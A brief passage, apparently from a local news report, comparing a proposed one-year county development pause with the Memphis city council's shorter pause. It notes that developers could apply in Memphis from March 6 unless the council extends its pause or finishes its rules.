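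The county's pause would probably apply mainly to land outside the city limits, which the council's pause does not cover. A one-year county pause could outlast the city's by about nine months. Unless the council extends its pause or finishes its rules, a developer barred from applying in the rest of the county could apply in Memphis from March 6.
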